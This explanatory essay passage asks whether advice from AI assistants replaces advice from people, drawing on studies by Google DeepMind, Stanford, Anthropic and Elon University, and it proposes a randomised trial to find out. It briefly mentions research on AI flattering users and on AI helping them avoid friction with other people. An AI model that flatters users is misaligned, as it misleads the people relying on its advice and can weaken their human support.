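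Some of the evidence suggests that AI advice may replace advice from other people. After five days, people in two of the three groups in the Google DeepMind study felt less comfortable asking others for advice. Cheng, who led the experiments on flattery, told Stanford University (2026) that AI "makes it really easy to avoid friction with other people", and that such friction can be good for a relationship. Some of the most dependent users in the December 2025 sample dismissed the help they already had, saying that years of therapy had fixed nothing or that their family would be no use. Sharma and colleagues found that most of these users still had at least some support from other people.

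There is also evidence for the opposite view. Some of Claude's users say they came because they could not reach or afford a professional. Others may have plenty of friends but nobody they can ask about a particular problem. A man who suspects his wife of an affair may not want their mutual friends to know. Many people in Elon University's survey had told AI things they would not tell other people. Without AI, they might have told no one, or written to a stranger at a newspaper.

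Anthropic found that 22% of people who asked Claude for guidance mentioned another source of support, which seems to be the only figure that bears directly on the question. The other 78% may also have had somebody to turn to, since most people who ask whether to text a former boyfriend have no reason to mention that they have a sister. The 22% may have been using Claude in addition to other people rather than in place of them. A woman who writes "my sister thinks I should leave him" has already asked her sister, so the assistant may be a second opinion.

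Even a complete transcript cannot show whether an assistant replaced a human adviser, because it records only what the user did. Imagine 100 people who each ask an assistant about a quarrel. Without it, perhaps 60 would have asked nobody, 30 a friend and 10 a counsellor, in which case the assistant has mainly brought advice to people who would have had none. But if 10 would have asked nobody, 60 a friend and 30 a counsellor, it has mainly drawn people away from human advisers. All 100 conversations could be the same, word for word, in both cases. Anthropic says it cannot measure whom people would have asked, and proposes interviewing them afterwards. Interviews would help, though people are not very good at saying what they would have done without something they use every day.

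A trial would do better. Researchers could recruit people who seldom use an assistant, give a random half of them a subscription and encouragement to use it for personal problems, and have everyone keep a diary of whom they consulted. If the group with subscriptions talked to friends less than the other group did, the assistant would be replacing friends. If more of that group got advice from any source, the assistant would be reaching people who would otherwise have gone without. Both could easily happen at once, to different people or to the same person with different problems. Ethan Kross, a psychologist quoted by the University of Michigan, calls it "enormously disconcerting" that researchers know so little about what advice people get from AI and how it affects them.

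Even if the machine's advice is as good as the raters think, its effect depends on who the person would have asked instead. For someone who would have asked nobody, a sensible reply from an assistant is a gain, and it needn't be better than a columnist's. Someone who would have asked a friend may get a clearer and more patient answer from the assistant but still lose something. The friend has probably met the husband and may know his side of the story. And if nobody asks her for advice, she may not find out that the marriage is in trouble, so she won't ring the following week to see how things are.
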